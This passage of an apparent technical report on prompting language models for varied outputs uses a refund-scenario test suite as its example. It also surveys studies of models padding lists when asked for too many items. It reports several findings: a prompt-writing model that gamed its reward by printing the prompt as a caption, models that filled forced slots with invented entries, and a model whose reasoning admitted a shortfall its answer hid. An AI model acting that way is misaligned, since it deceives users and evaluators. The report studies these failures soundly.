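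| | Variation on the requested axis | Variation of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt four times | 0.124 | 0.194 |
| Noise added | 0.293 | 0.540 |
| Axis in the instruction, untrained | 0.268 | 0.300 |
| Axis in the instruction, trained | 0.379 | 0.452 |

The untrained model almost matched the noise method on the axis the user cared about, with much less unrequested change. Stating the axis, even without training, also raised human ratings of variation along it. Across four generators, raters gave the untrained model 5.6 to 6.9 out of 10, compared with 2.4 to 3.9 for repeated prompts and 7.4 to 8.3 for the trained model.

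However, a person may not know all the ways real cases vary, and examples can reveal the ones they miss. Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, give a language model small groups of real items and ask what the items share and how they differ. The model merges duplicate properties into one list, then labels every example with the properties that apply. The resulting table shows how often each property occurs and which properties occur together, and a program draws new combinations from it.

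One of their experiments is close to the refund team's situation. Language models played users who bring coding problems to an assistant, and the researchers compared these simulated users with 5,000 real ones. They grouped the real users by behaviour and measured the share of groups in which at least one simulated user appeared. Using axes drawn from 600 other real conversations raised the share from 63% to 78% for GPT-5.5 and from 30% to 73% for GPT-4o. Assigning each simulated user a ready-made persona from a public collection lowered the share for four of the five models. So a team that has records of past refund conversations would do well to look for axes there before inventing customers.

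Examples are less useful if nobody extracts the axes from them. In another experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote weather reports for ten cities. When the prompt named only the city, the reports covered 21% of the combinations of conditions that occurred there in a later year. With 300 sample reports in the prompt, coverage was 24%. When the prompt gave specific values from axes extracted from those same samples, coverage was 68%.

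Mined axes also did better than a fixed set of stylistic ones. For ten images from GPT Image 2, the average Vendi score was 2.16 with the bare prompt, 4.32 when a model rewrote the prompt ten ways to vary composition, lighting, focus, viewpoint and treatment, and 6.73 with mined properties. But each mined description contained up to 20 specific properties, so part of the gain may come from extra detail.

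Even with good axes, it seems unwise to let the model choose the combinations. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had models assemble research ideas by picking elements from a given stock. Claude put the same element, sparse autoencoders, in 42.67% of its selections, and Gemini put it in 25.67%. Uniform random choice gave the most variety. (Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, also draw the values by an outside random process, and let later choices depend on earlier ones.)

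It probably works best for the model to suggest many axes, using real examples if there are any, and for the person to keep the few that matter. A program can then select the combinations.

### Satisfying the axes cheaply

If the clause is only "vary the scenarios along four axes", the model can choose product, tone, length and the customer's city. Every pair of scenarios will then differ on several axes, but the shop will approve the refund in all of them. Naming the axes prevents this, but if the model supplies the values, it can still list the same value twice in different words, such as "changed mind" and "no longer wants it" as reasons for a refund. Hayati and colleagues found that "joy" and "happiness" could appear as separate criteria, and had to group such synonyms before counting.

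A model can also be given a value and fail to produce it. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, an automated judge found only 62% to 71% of the requested properties in the images, depending on the generator. The share rose to between 78% and 80% when a language model first turned the list of properties into a coherent scene description. Some axes are harder to vary than others, and Khanuja and colleagues could not get reliable variation in camera angle from instructions alone. A text model fails in the same way when it writes a scenario labelled "outside policy" in which the customer bought a kettle nine days ago, within the 30-day limit. It helps to define the value by the fact that makes it true, for example "outside policy: delivered more than 30 days before the request".

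If a prompt insists that a value be visible, the model can comply by printing the label. The Keyword prompt forbids the model to list or explain its axis values, yet one of the baby names comes back as "Manu — Austronesian / island-language origin", which is hardly more than the label. The language model that writes *T-DIG*'s detailed prompts learned a similar shortcut in training. It raised its score for matching the user's prompt by having that prompt printed in the picture as a caption. When Khanuja and colleagues rewarded only variation on the axis, the variation score rose from 0.333 to 0.617, but the score for matching the prompt fell from 0.865 to 0.228. The effect should be weaker in ordinary use, because a prompt doesn't train the model, but a clause about difference should still repeat what every item must have in common.

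Axes that vary together are harder to spot. Among the 160 real folding chairs that Triaridis and colleagues collected, 95% of those with metal feet had a tubular frame, compared with 6% of the others. A scenario writer may link axes in a similar way, making every customer without proof angry and every customer with an order number polite. Proof and behaviour then add 2 to the Hamming distance but supply only one real difference, and the team never learns how the assistant treats a polite customer without proof. Triaridis and colleagues keep such links on purpose, and they are worth keeping in a simulation that should resemble real customers, but in a test suite they hide cases. A small table with proof in the rows and behaviour in the columns will show which combinations are missing.

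A larger flaw in the refund clause is that a model can follow it exactly and still write ten scenarios in which every customer is entitled to a refund. Suppose every scenario falls inside the policy, so that scenarios can differ only in reason, proof and behaviour. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairings of proof and behaviour, and the five reasons can be assigned to them so that no reason appears twice with the same proof or the same behaviour. Any two of the resulting twelve scenarios differ on at least two axes, so any ten of them satisfy the clause. The clause allows this because it limits how similar two scenarios can be but doesn't require any particular value to appear. The selection procedure would have prevented it, because its second pick always differs from the first on all four axes.

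## Requiring coverage of listed categories instead of a number of items

A category coverage rule requires at least one item for each category on a list, which a distance rule does not. Instead of "Give ten scenarios", the team writes "Give at least one scenario for each of these five refund reasons: changed mind, arrived damaged, wrong item sent, stopped working, never arrived." Nine scenarios about changed minds and none about a parcel that never arrived would no longer meet the instruction.

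This clause has a different logical form from a clause about axes. Categories divide the possible items once, and each category needs a member. Axes apply to every item, so each scenario has a reason, a proof of purchase, a policy status and a behaviour. If $S$ is the finished set, $k(x)$ is the category of item $x$ and $d_H$ is the Hamming distance, the two requirements are

$$\text{coverage: } \forall c\ \exists x \in S:\ k(x) = c, \qquad \text{distance: } \forall x \neq y \in S:\ d_H(x,y) \geq 2.$$

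A set of scenarios can satisfy either the coverage requirement or the distance rule without satisfying the other. One scenario for each reason plus five copies of the first satisfies coverage but breaks the distance rule. Ten scenarios that all fall inside the shop's policy can satisfy the distance rule, but they fail coverage if "outside policy" is a required category.

A coverage requirement ensures variety only across the listed categories. Five scenarios that each cover a different refund reason could all end in an approved refund, so refund reasons make a poor list for a team that wants to test decisions.

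### Counting ideas and counting kinds

Psychologists who test creativity have long scored the number of ideas separately from their range. In the Alternative Uses Task, developed by J. P. Guilford and colleagues, people think of unusual uses for an everyday object. The Torrance Tests of 1966 assess fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, according to *Problems in the Assessment of Creativity*. RemNote's study guide *Creativity* defines fluency as the number of valid responses and flexibility as how many different kinds of idea they represent. Someone who would use a brick to build a wall, a shed and a chimney has a fluency of 3 but a flexibility of 1, because all three uses are building. The invented refund reply has a fluency of 10 and a flexibility of 1. The instruction "give ten scenarios" sets a target only for fluency.

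In these tests, a scorer sorts the answers into categories after the model has written them. A coverage clause gives the model the categories in advance, which makes it easier to produce varied answers, but also answers that only look varied.

Software testers have a closer precedent. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes a procedure in which an engineer analyses what a program should do and writes formal test specifications. A tool then generates descriptions of the tests, and the engineer adds constraints to control their number. Ostrand and Balcer use "category" differently from this report, to mean something closer to an axis, such as proof of purchase. A category's "choices" are its values, such as "order number" or "none".

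With this method, "cover" can mean several things. The four refund axes from the previous section have 5 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 120 combinations, or 108 after removing the 12 that pair "never arrived" with "outside policy". Five scenarios are enough to include every value at least once, as the five in that section's table happen to do. Covering every pair of values takes at least 20, because each of the five reasons has to appear with each of the four behaviours. Gay (2016), in a university lecture on testing, presents combinatorial interaction testing as a way to cover such combinations with few tests. If the clause is only "cover all the cases", the model can choose 5, 20 or all 108 scenarios, and it will probably choose whichever takes the least work.

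### Categories a model knows but rarely uses

Asking only for a number of items does little to bring out rare categories. *SimpleStrat* (Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, when asked to name a US state, put 87% of its probability on California. If the other 49 states split the remaining 13% equally, at about 0.27% each, 100 separate calls would find only about 11 of them. The same model can still explain how the states divide, for instance into those east and west of the Mississippi.

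SimpleStrat uses that knowledge in three steps. First, the model proposes true-or-false properties that would split the valid answers roughly in half, tries each one on examples, and drops any that mentions a candidate answer. Next, it estimates the share of valid answers with each property, removes redundant properties, and keeps at most three. A program then randomly draws "true" or "false" for each property according to those shares and adds the results to the request.

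Three properties make up to eight categories, which statisticians call strata. The estimated share of a stratum is the product of the shares of its parts:

$$\rho(l_1, \dots, l_m) = \prod_i \rho_i(l_i).$$

The formula assumes that the properties are independent. If one is the negation of another and each has a share of 0.5, it gives a quarter of the draws to a combination that no answer can fit. The model may then reply "Invalid", and the program draws again.

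Wong and colleagues tested SimpleStrat on 105 questions with an average of 28.7 valid answers each, sending every question to GPT-4o 100 times. The share of valid answers found rose by about 0.2 on ten hand-picked questions, but by at most about 0.05 on the questions generated from a database. Accuracy stayed about the same. When asked to name one of the Great Lakes at a high randomness setting, GPT-4o without SimpleStrat named Huron once in 100 calls and never named Ontario, while SimpleStrat found all five lakes.

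The small gain on most of the questions suggests that the method needs a subject that divides into familiar categories. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model choosing good properties and estimating their shares correctly. They tested only short factual answers, so it is unclear whether a list of categories helps with longer, invented items.

### Five directions and thirty items for each

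Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, applied the idea to creative tasks, which have no complete list of valid answers. In one planning call, they asked the model for exactly five broad directions, or "semantic strata", for a task. The prompt ruled out distinctions of tone, length or wording, and any direction that named a specific answer. The model also filled in a "why_distinct" field for each direction. They then made 150 separate calls, 30 for each direction, and told the model to follow the direction without mentioning its label.

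The tasks were four short stories, five everyday objects from the Alternative Uses Task and three advertising slogans. Ibrahim and colleagues compared six methods on these tasks, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each method once with a plain request for a "novel and appropriate" response and once with an added sentence asking the model to make the response "stand out from other responses that might be generated for this same task". Each pool had 150 items, for a total of 64,800.

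Four of the methods show the model earlier outputs. They first generate a pool of 150 items, then a second pool in which each call includes one or more items from the first. When earlier items are shown, the "stand out" version also adds a request for a response that stands out from them.

The table gives two measures of diversity for all twelve conditions, averaged over the models and over samples of up to 150 items from each pool. The first is mean pairwise embedding distance. The second divides the outputs for each prompt into 12 or 15 regions of similar content and measures how evenly a pool fills them, from 0 (all in one region) to 1 (perfectly even).

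| What each call sees besides the task | Distance, plain | Distance, "stand out" | Spread over regions, plain | Spread over regions, "stand out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| One of five directions | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| The same three earlier outputs for all calls | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Its own earlier output | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Its own and one other | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
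| Its own and two others | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The directions produced the greatest distance, and the methods that show each call its own earlier output spread the items slightly more evenly. Both did much better than the "stand out" sentence alone. Showing every call the same three examples worked less well, perhaps because it pushed all the new items away from the same places.

Short lists benefit too. With directions and the "stand out" sentence, an average of 7.4 randomly sampled items matched the spread of a pool of 150 from plain independent calls. With the sentence alone, matching that spread took 17.9 items, and some pools never matched it.

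The next table shows how much each approach raised the mean distance of a full pool above that of plain independent calls.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stand out" alone | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Directions and "stand out" | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Best result when calls saw others' outputs | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the last two rows are too close to separate, so the main argument for directions is that they use fewer tokens. With GPT-5.4, the "stand out" sentence took 1.1 times as many tokens as plain calls, directions with that sentence took 1.61 times as many, and showing each call its own output and two others took 3.71 times as many. These totals include the planning call and the first pool. Planning is only one call in 151, so most of the extra tokens for directions probably come from repeating their descriptions in every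 prompt. For all three models, directions with the "stand out" sentence gave the largest gain in distance per token.

Automatic scores showed no loss of quality, though no person rated the results. The "stand out" sentence alone raised the scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. For Claude, the largest gain came from combining directions with that sentence. For the other two models, it came from showing each call three earlier outputs. However, the slogan score partly measures variety, because it rewards phrases that other slogans don't use. When Ibrahim and colleagues left the slogans out, directions with the plain request no longer gave a reliable gain in quality, but directions with the "stand out" sentence still did.

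Mean distance also favours directions, because it can reward a set full of duplicates. Five unrelated ideas, one for each direction, would score 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even if the model repeated each of them 30 times, since 9,000 of the 11,175 pairs would still consist of unrelated ideas. The real pools were far less repetitive, but the study's other measures also suggest that directions are better at reaching distant regions than at preventing repetition inside them. The methods that showed the model its earlier output on each call scored highest on the distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, which falls when a pool contains near-copies.

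### A tree of approaches

Categories can also have subcategories. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) introduced GROOT, a method in which a model draws a decision tree of ways to solve a problem. For a programming problem, the main branches are different strategies, and the smaller ones are choices within a strategy. The model then picks four paths from root to leaf that "best combine coverage of different strategies with likelihood of success" and describes each path as an approach. A separate call writes a solution from each description.

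The comparison method adapts the prompt from *Verbalized Sampling* to ask for a flat list of four approaches, each with an estimated probability, but doesn't specify how they should differ. Gurung and colleagues used both methods, as well as ordinary independent calls, on programming problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 independent attempts. The table shows how many of these problems Nemotron 3 Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved at least once.

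| Attempts per problem | Independent calls | Flat list | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | 137 | 115 |
| 8 | 97 | 233 | 197 |

Another small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 155 of 1,833 hard problems in four attempts with the tree and 42 with independent calls. Gurung and colleagues estimate that independent calls would need about 26 attempts per problem to match the tree. This exaggerates the tree's advantage, because independent calls had almost always failed on every problem selected. The attempt budgets also leave out the planning call.

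The tree does no better than a flat list on these counts. Gurung and colleagues expected structure to suit programming, where the choice of algorithm limits later choices, but Nemotron solved more problems with the flat list. Most of the benefit seems to come from committing to an approach before writing the solution.

The work was mainly meant to produce training data, and the training results are separate evidence that the approaches differed in useful ways. Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions and tested it on hard problems from two other collections. Within 64 attempts, it solved 5.2% of them after training on independent solutions, 15.5% after training on solutions from the tree and 17.5% after training on those from the flat list. Training only on failed solutions still gave 12.8% with the tree and 14.8% with the list, so the larger supply of correct answers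 can't explain the whole gain.

### Drawing up the list

In all three studies the model wrote the list, and none compared it with a list written by a person. A planning call takes little compute and often finds categories that the model would rarely produce otherwise. But Ibrahim and colleagues use one plan for a whole pool, so any category missing from the plan will probably be missing from all 150 items. The refund team also has information that the model lacks, such as which mistakes have cost the shop money. As with axes, it makes sense for the model to draft the list and the team to edit it. Wong and colleagues recommend a similar inspection for critical uses, because a model's biases about race and gender can affect the categories it proposes.

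For testing decisions, a better list than the five refund reasons would name the facts that change what the assistant should do:

"Write ten scenarios: one where a refund is due, two where the deadline has passed, two where there is no proof of purchase, two where the refund has already been paid, two where the customer asks for the refund on a different card, and one with a problem not listed here. Count each scenario in only one category."

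The last sentence deals with overlap. A customer who missed the deadline and also wants the money on a different card fits two headings. If one scenario can count for both, the model can cover the list with fewer scenarios, and if the assistant refuses the refund, the team can't tell which problem led to the refusal. The simplest remedy is to allow only one problem per scenario. A team that wants to test combinations can add a separate heading for them.

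Model-written lists can overlap in less obvious ways. One of GROOT's published trees plans a scene in a novel in which two tipsy flatmates struggle with their front door. One main branch has a neighbour interrupt their flirtation, and another describes a private exchange "disrupted by external force", so a single scene could satisfy both. The team can look for such pairs by trying to write one item that fits two headings. If that's easy, the team needs to merge the headings or define the boundary between them more sharply.

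The category for "a problem not listed here" can reveal cases the team forgot, such as a customer returning a gift that someone else bought. A list of named categories can always have gaps, unlike SimpleStrat's strata, which cover every answer because an answer either has a property or lacks it. None of the three studies tested an "other" category. The model might fill it with a familiar case in different words, such as a customer who "lost the receipt". Asking the model to also name the category missing from the list makes this easier to spot.

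Quotas matter because "at least one of each" lets the model put everything else in the easiest category. Drawing categories at random doesn't guarantee coverage either. If ten scenarios fall at random into five equally likely categories, the chance that all five appear is

$$\frac{5!\,S(10,5)}{5^{10}} = \frac{5{,}103{,}000}{9{,}765{,}625} \approx 0.52,$$

where $S(10,5) = 42{,}525$ is the number of ways to split ten items into five non-empty groups. Almost half of such lists would miss a category. Fixed numbers avoid this.

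The number of items required from each category need not match how common that category is. SimpleStrat normally draws from each stratum in proportion to its estimated share of valid answers, which works when the sample should resemble the whole. But Wong and colleagues note that someone choosing a baby name may want equal numbers of girls' and boys' names, although more girls' names exist. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all directions equal space because they wanted breadth. For the refund tests, the quotas should probably depend on risk. Routine approvals may be the shop's most common requests, but one test of them is enough because the assistant is unlikely to get them wrong.

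### Filling the categories cheaply

A model can meet every quota and still put the wrong item under a heading. Under "refund already paid", it might write about a customer whose earlier refund was for a different order. The shop still owes this customer a refund, so the scenario is another routine approval, but a program that counts headings will accept it.

GROOT's published examples contain a similar case. One problem is to count the trains that run entirely within given stretches of a railway line. The first path on the tree checks every train for every question, and its description includes a warning that this is too slow. The program written for that path instead sorts the trains and keeps running totals in an efficient data structure, which is essentially the method on another branch. The program is correct, but it doesn't use the approach it is supposed to represent. Gurung and colleagues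 automatically discard responses that refer to the approach they received, but they report no check that a solution follows it. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise kept every output regardless of content, so their results show that the pools became broader, but not how many items matched their direction.

Adding a defining fact to each category makes this harder, as it does with the values on an axis. For example, "Refund already paid: the shop has sent the money for this same item" excludes the customer with two orders.

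When a category's quota exceeds one, the model is likely to repeat itself within that category. For "no proof of purchase", it might write about a customer who lost the confirmation email and another who deleted it. Every heading is covered, but nothing in the clause prevents the repetition. The clause can prevent it by adding an axis of variation within each category, such as "Where a heading has two scenarios, the customer mentions the problem in one and hides it in the other." The team then gets two different tests of the same rule. For quotas as large as Ibrahim and colleagues' 30 items per direction, one extra axis won't be enough, and the headings need subdividing.

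Models can also fill hard categories with entries that don't really belong in them. In the train problem, for example, the fourth path proposes a binary search, but its description concludes that the approach "is invalid and misapplies binary search". The model still submitted it as one of its four approaches. The resulting program passed the tests, so it must have used some other method. The category had no real member, but the model supplied an entry because it was asked for four paths.

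More often, the category is real but takes effort to fill well. A scenario that reads "A customer asks for a second refund" covers the category but tests very little, because it gives the assistant no order, no date and no misleading story to see through. The clause can set a minimum for every item, such as "Each scenario must include the order history the assistant can see and the customer's opening message." A model can still write a dull scenario under that rule, but it has to decide what the records show and what the customer claims, which the test depends on.

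## Setting the number and allowing a shorter list

A quota such as "two where the refund has already been paid" can be met only if two distinct scenarios fit that description. Any number in a request can be too high in the same way. When a task asks for $k$ items and only $n < k$ exist, the list has $k - n$ places that no real item can fill. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) calls these forced slots. For example, if the refund team counts scenarios as distinct only when their final decisions differ, and that leaves three scenarios, then "give ten" creates seven forced slots.

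When an instruction asks for more items than exist, a model can fill the extra slots with repeats, real items of the wrong kind, or inventions. It can also return fewer items, with or without a note that nothing more exists. A shortfall permission is wording that allows a shorter list, such as "fewer is fine".

### Twenty-five planets

A model asked for more items than exist may fill the list with false answers and repeats. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) wrote 95 questions with at most ten correct answers each and prompted models for 25. One prompt began "The following 25 planets are in our solar system". The model listed the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, then twelve repeats from those five. Most lists followed the same order, from correct answers to false ones to repeats. Ivgi and colleagues call the false answers hallucinations, though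 the ones in this list are real bodies that aren't planets.

Larger models repeated answers less often but gave more false ones, which are harder to spot than repeats. This was still true when the prompt didn't mention a number. Across the Pythia family, repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list as the models grew, while false answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Models like these haven't been trained to follow instructions and rarely end a text on their own, so removing the number couldn't help them much.

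Letting models stop early didn't help much either. Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they couldn't recall more. Nearly all of them gave more false answers than they had without these instructions. The models are old, though, and most newer ones respond better to such wording.

### One email, three requests

Barali and Paudel studied the same problem with documents instead of memory. They collected 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and passages from novels, and determined how many items of a given kind each contained, from none to six. They then asked eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to list all the items as JSON, a text format that programs can read. A JSON request usually comes with a schema, which describes the required structure and can set a minimum length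 for a list.

One email contains a single request, a question about how much of his time a colleague expects to spend on certain matters. When the schema required at least three items, the model Qwen3.5-9B returned that question, the next sentence of the email (which asks for nothing) and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

The main results cover documents with fewer items than the stated number, which was 3 or 5. A list counts as padded if it has more entries, not counting repeats and placeholders such as "N/A", than the document has real items. With no number in the prompt, 34.5% of lists were padded, because models often mistake other text for an item. A minimum in the schema raised the share to 55.4%. The share reached 90.1% when the software running the model also enforced the minimum by preventing the model from closing the list early.

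Barali and Paudel had registered five comparisons before the full run:

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Minimum of 5 instead of 3, where at most two items exist | +0.61 entries |
| Minimum shown, compared with no number | +0.62 entries |
| Minimum shown, compared with a maximum shown | +1.11 entries |
| "Exactly k" in words, compared with "up to k" | +0.10 entries |
| "N/A" allowed under an enforced minimum, compared with not allowed | −0.54 excess entries per forced slot |

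All five differences are statistically clear. The last one uses a different unit. If a list has $L$ entries, the excess per forced slot is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ L - n)}{k - n}.$$

The email with one request and three entries scores $(3-1)/(3-1) = 1$, so the model filled every forced slot.

Other comparisons also support the conclusion that the minimum causes padding. A minimum did not lengthen the lists when the document already contained enough items. A maximum changes the prompt about as much as a minimum does, but it left the share of padded lists at 35.7%. Ordinary extraction errors don't explain the result. On documents where a model had returned the right number of entries without being given a number, adding a minimum led to padding 35.2% of the time, compared with 5.0% for adding a maximum.

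Six of the eight models wrote clearly longer lists, by between 0.26 and 1.68 entries. The two smallest did not, and one of them often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, which the scoring treated as an empty list. Without that model, the rise is from 35.0% to 59.8%. Barali and Paudel also ran larger open-weight models through hosted services, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All of these wrote longer lists, with DeepSeek V3.2 adding 2.39 entries on average.

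One could object that the minimum is an instruction and the models followed it. Barali and Paudel decided in advance that "List all the requests" takes priority over the minimum, because a schema is usually written before anyone has seen the document, and because padding makes a correct short list incorrect. A reader who rejects that ranking can still accept the change in length, which doesn't depend on it. The objection also implies that whoever sets the minimum can prevent much of the padding by changing it.

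Even a minimum of one can lead models to list items that aren't there. On 105 documents with no items, models listed something in 34.9% of cases when given no number, 42.3% when given a minimum of one, and 82.4% when the software enforced that minimum. In practice, a minimum of one is more common than a higher one. Of 9,542 public schemas that Barali and Paudel checked, 7.7% required at least one entry in a list of text or records, and only 0.3% required two or more. But when people request several different items, they routinely ask for ten.

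### Padding made of real material

When the prompt stated a minimum, an automatic matcher classed 62.9% of the extra entries as real text of the wrong kind, like Alan's sign-off, and 29.5% as inventions. Nearly all the rest came from splitting one true item in two. For example, when a prompt asked for at least five quotations from a passage with only three, gpt-oss-20b cut two of them in half.

The matcher is less reliable when it labels an entry as invented. Barali and Paudel labelled 400 entries by hand and agreed with 85% of the matcher's wrong-kind labels but only 69% of its invented labels. Adjusting for this brings the share of invented entries closer to 23%. A simpler test, which doesn't need the matcher, is to have a program search the document for each entry. This search found 46.6% of the extra entries word for word.

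The refund scenarios have no source document to search, so even this partial check isn't possible. Padding in them would probably take similar forms. A question about where a parcel is would be a realistic customer enquiry, but not a refund request. One missed deadline can become two scenarios if the customer learns of the refusal in the first and complains about it in the second.

### A number can also hide real items

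The number stated in a prompt can shorten a list as well as lengthen it. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages written by learners of English, each with three to seven annotated errors. In one prompt, Yang told the models that the passage contained "exactly" two more errors than it did, and in another, two fewer (with a minimum of one). The stated number differed by four between the two prompts, and the number of errors that GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models reported differed by 3.3 to 3.7. For two Gemini models, the difference was about 0.2 or less, but this isn't clearly a strength, because they reported too few errors whatever the prompt.

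In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, the model kept that valid correction, added five false ones, mostly about spaces before punctuation, and still missed the other three errors. In another passage with four annotated errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed eleven when the prompt gave no number and two when the prompt gave the number as two.

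Giving the correct number improved the models' counts much more than their corrections. On 83 of the passages, the score for matching the count rose by 0.22 on average, while the score for the corrections rose by 0.04. On a rougher score based on the models' descriptions of the errors, all six models did best when the stated number was too low. That score favours short lists because it gives more weight to avoiding false errors than to finding all the real ones. Still, the result suggests that asking for too few items is reasonable when false items do much more harm than missing ones.

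Yang's prompts stated a supposed fact about the text instead of requesting a quantity, and a model has some reason to trust what a user tells it. But Barali and Paudel found that ordinary requests had a similar effect, shortening some lists and lengthening others. Compared with "List all", "up to k" and "exactly k" made lists shorter on average because they cut the longest ones. More lists also ran past the true number, so average length can fall while padding becomes more common.

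### What the remedies cost

The table compares the eight conditions that Barali and Paudel tested. Missed items are shown as a share of all real items in the documents that had any. The column on notes leaves out padded lists and is a lower bound, since the scoring rules didn't cover every way of saying that a list is short.

| Condition | Padded lists | Lists that note the shortfall | Real items missed |
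|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| "Up to k" in words | 42.7% | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k" in words | 50.9% | 0.6% | 21.6% |
| Maximum shown | 35.7% | 0.2% | 20.9% |
| Minimum shown | 55.4% | 5.6% | 18.2% |
| Minimum shown, "fewer is fine" | 31.0% | 2.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 48.0% | 13.6% |

The "fewer is fine" condition added one sentence to the prompt: "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." This more than cancelled the minimum's effect on padding, but it also led models to miss more items, and the size of that increase depended heavily on the model. For Gemma 4 31B, the sentence cut padded lists from 62.5% to 16.0%, while missed items rose only from 5.2% to 7.9%. For Olmo 3.1 32B, padding fell from 57.8% to 18.7%, but missed items rose from 12.9% to 34.6%. Both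 DeepSeek models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3-235B kept padding, and still returned longer lists with the added sentence than with no number at all.

Models had permission to explain a shortfall, but only 2.0% of the lists included a note about one, so a reader couldn't tell a complete short list from one that had stopped too soon.

"Up to k" sounds like a permission, but it padded more lists than giving no number. The exact words made some difference. "Do not include more than k requests" produced padding in 40.0% of cases and "Return maximum k requests" in 45.9%. All these phrases replaced the instruction to list everything, so part of their effect may come from losing the word "all". "Up to k" did strike the best balance between false and missing entries, as measured by F1:

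$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of entries that are real items and $R$ is the share of real items found. With $P = 0.48$ and $R = 0.80$, "up to k" scored 0.60. Lists without a number scored 0.53, and an enforced minimum scored 0.50 because its thoroughness came with so much padding.

Models can use an "N/A" option too little or too much. The two smallest models rarely used it and still padded more than 80% of their lists. Ministral 3 14B used it so often that it padded only 24.3% of its lists, but the share of items it missed rose from 9.9% to 29.4%. Writing "N/A" meets an enforced minimum with less work than finding another item.

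### Formats with no place for "none"

A permission may fail if the answer format contradicts it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed 13 models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how the public reacted. The only honest answer is that there is no evidence. Models answered in prose, in a form with an "insufficient evidence" option for every field, or in a form with required fields and no such option. The table gives the share of responses that invented a reaction.

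| Model | Prose | Form with an exit | Form without an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Claude Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't do so honestly. Claude Opus also refused in most of its trials. These refusals are honest, but a program that requires a completed form will treat them as failures.

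Usman also tested an instruction not to infer the public's mood. In prose, it cut inventions from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it had no effect on four of six models, though there were only ten trials per model. The lesson for the refund team is to put the permission in the template as well as in the prompt. If the template has ten numbered rows, the seven still empty after the third scenario work against "fewer is fine."

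The kind of field matters too. In a second test, a support ticket logged a phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in a required mood from a fixed set of choices in all 20 trials, but it never invented a customer quotation, because a free-text field has room for "no quote available". It invented complaints in only 3 of 20 trials, although the form set a minimum length for the list. Usman groups such lists with fixed choices as places where no disclaimer fits, but this result suggests that lists leave more room for one than fixed choices do.

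This is also a reason not to assume that closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, pad lists as often as open ones. Barali and Paudel tested no closed models. Yang and Usman tested GPT and Claude models, but Yang told them how many errors to expect, and Usman's inputs contained no true answers. There is little data on how often closed models pad a list when some real items exist, but fewer than the task asks for.

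### Sending a short list back

Software that requires a minimum number of entries often returns a short reply to the model with an error message. Barali and Paudel did this once for every readable reply that fell below the minimum. Among the returned replies for which too few items existed, padding rose steeply:

| Model | Padded before | Padded after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
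| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |

Many of the original replies were correct, and the error message made them worse. Typing "You gave me seven, I asked for ten" probably does the same thing. Barali and Paudel didn't test an error message that also allowed a shorter list.

More reasoning before the answer doesn't solve the problem. When the prompt showed a minimum, Qwen3.5-9B padded 81% to 83% of lists with reasoning on, compared with 43% to 47% with it off. Gemma's share rose slightly, from 61.8% to 66.1%. In 88% to 89% of Qwen's padded answers, the visible reasoning contained a phrase acknowledging that there were too few items. The figure was 59% for Gemma and 30% for Kimi K3. These phrase counts are approximate because they come from an automatic search. Qwen, at least, often noted the shortfall in its reasoning but not in its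 answer, so it may help to ask for it in the answer.

### When nobody knows how many exist

In these experiments, the researchers knew how many true items there were, but the refund team doesn't know how many distinct refund scenarios there are. That number depends on how finely the team divides them, and nobody can look it up in a document. A reply with six scenarios might be complete, or the model might have stopped as soon as the wording allowed.

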